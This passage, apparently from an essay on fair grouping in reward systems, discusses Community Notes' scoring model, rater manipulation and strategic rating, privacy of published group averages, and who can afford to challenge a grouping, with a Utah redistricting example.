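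*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X chose a single dimension to avoid overfitting when there were few contributors. It refits the model with 200 dimensions, using 34.6 million ratings, to measure how similar raters were. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) defend keeping one dimension. They argue that extra dimensions may fit noise because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of notes, and they note that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. The point about sparse data is convincing, but the comparison with Congress is less so, because legislators vote along party lines and Community Notes has contributors in many countries.

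Two teams tested alternatives that keep the viewpoint scale but give raters unequal weight. Goyal and colleagues' version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy on high-traffic notes, and Alimohammadi and colleagues' version reduced the average prediction error by about 6%. So outsiders have used the release to challenge how X combines people's views, though they mostly challenged its weights and incentives. It is unclear whether X has changed anything in response. X develops the code internally before publishing it and has invited ideas for alternative scoring only "outside the core algorithm". It was, however, exploring ways to let people contribute to the core directly.

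Publishing code without the data and settings it needs is much less useful. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code X released for a different system, which ranks posts in users' feeds. They found 13 places where the release omits a model, service, list or setting that the running system depends on. They also point out that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs. A developer who published a clustering algorithm without the votes, or without the number of clusters, would likewise leave outsiders unable to check the groups.

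### Privacy in small groups

Publishing group rewards can reveal individuals' rewards. Person 3, whose reward under X is 8, can work out from a pair average of 5 that their partner's is 2. Publishing averages for several partitions can reveal more. There are three ways to pair persons 3, 4, 5 and 6, and anyone who saw the averages for all three could calculate all four rewards.

This is why the draft disclosure gives only the winner for each alternative. The developer could also publish averages only for larger groups, while keeping the small groups in the objective, or add random noise to the published figures. Changing one person's reward from 2 to 8 moves the average of a pair by 3 but the average of 100 people by only 0.06, so the noise needed to conceal one person would make a pair's average useless but barely affect the larger group's.

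None of these measures lets the public verify what happens to a very small group, so somebody has to see the full data in confidence. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, the EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to large platforms' non-public data under formal controls. Privacy is a good reason to restrict who sees the individual rewards, but it doesn't justify keeping the membership rule secret.

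### Adapting to published rules

People who know the rule for assigning groups may change their behaviour to move between them. Community Notes provides some evidence of this. In September 2022, X began to tie contributors' right to write notes to how well their ratings matched the eventual verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues rebuilt the viewpoint scores from the public data and found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, ratings also became less closely related to viewpoint. This is consistent with people hiding their disagreement, although X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at around the same time. Because the viewpoint score is calculated from ratings, people who rate strategically also change their own scores.

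The incentive came from rewarding agreement, so secrecy would not have prevented this. Contributors can see which notes succeed and learn what the system rewards. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that a minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Open code helps attackers find such weaknesses, but also helps researchers find and repair them. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the program's makers explains that, with open data and an open algorithm, they could not simply add up people's responses.

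Repairs can create new problems. Goyal and colleagues give more influence to raters whose ratings track the estimated quality of notes, which made simulated attacks much less effective. But the estimate comes from everybody's ratings, so weighting raters this way could bring back some of the pressure to conform.

A simpler protection for a developer who trains one version at a time is to record everyone's group before publishing the rule and apply later moves only to the next version. Person 3 then could not join persons 5 and 6 to make X win in the current version. This protection works less well for a system like Community Notes, which updates its scores continually.

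### Who can afford a challenge

Eight witnesses, six of them experts, testified at the two-day Utah hearing. The plaintiffs included the League of Women Voters of Utah, another organisation and individual voters. Two of those voters lived in Millcreek, a city the previous map had divided among all four districts. They could describe the harm but would have struggled to produce 10,000 alternative maps on their own.

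Organisations can bring complaints for people who lack the money or expertise, but they choose which complaints to bring. A developer could make complaints easier to bring by calculating the result of any reasonable alternative grouping that a stakeholder names. Because the developer has already estimated the rewards, comparing finished policies under a new partition takes almost no computing power. Training a new policy takes far more, so the reviewing body could require it only if the comparison reveals a serious problem. The developer could also pay for an independent adviser whom the stakeholders choose. Public data also helps, as it let academics analyse Community Notes without suing for access.

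The better-off can use these procedures too. If the developer chose the packed pairs, persons 1 to 4 would have reason to object, and could point out that only three of the fifteen possible pairings select Y. A reviewing body that treated rarity as proof of abuse would agree with them and leave persons 5 and 6 with 2. The body therefore needs a published standard, such as whether a partition hides large differences between members of the same group. Under that standard, it would uphold the packed pairs and reject the department pairs.
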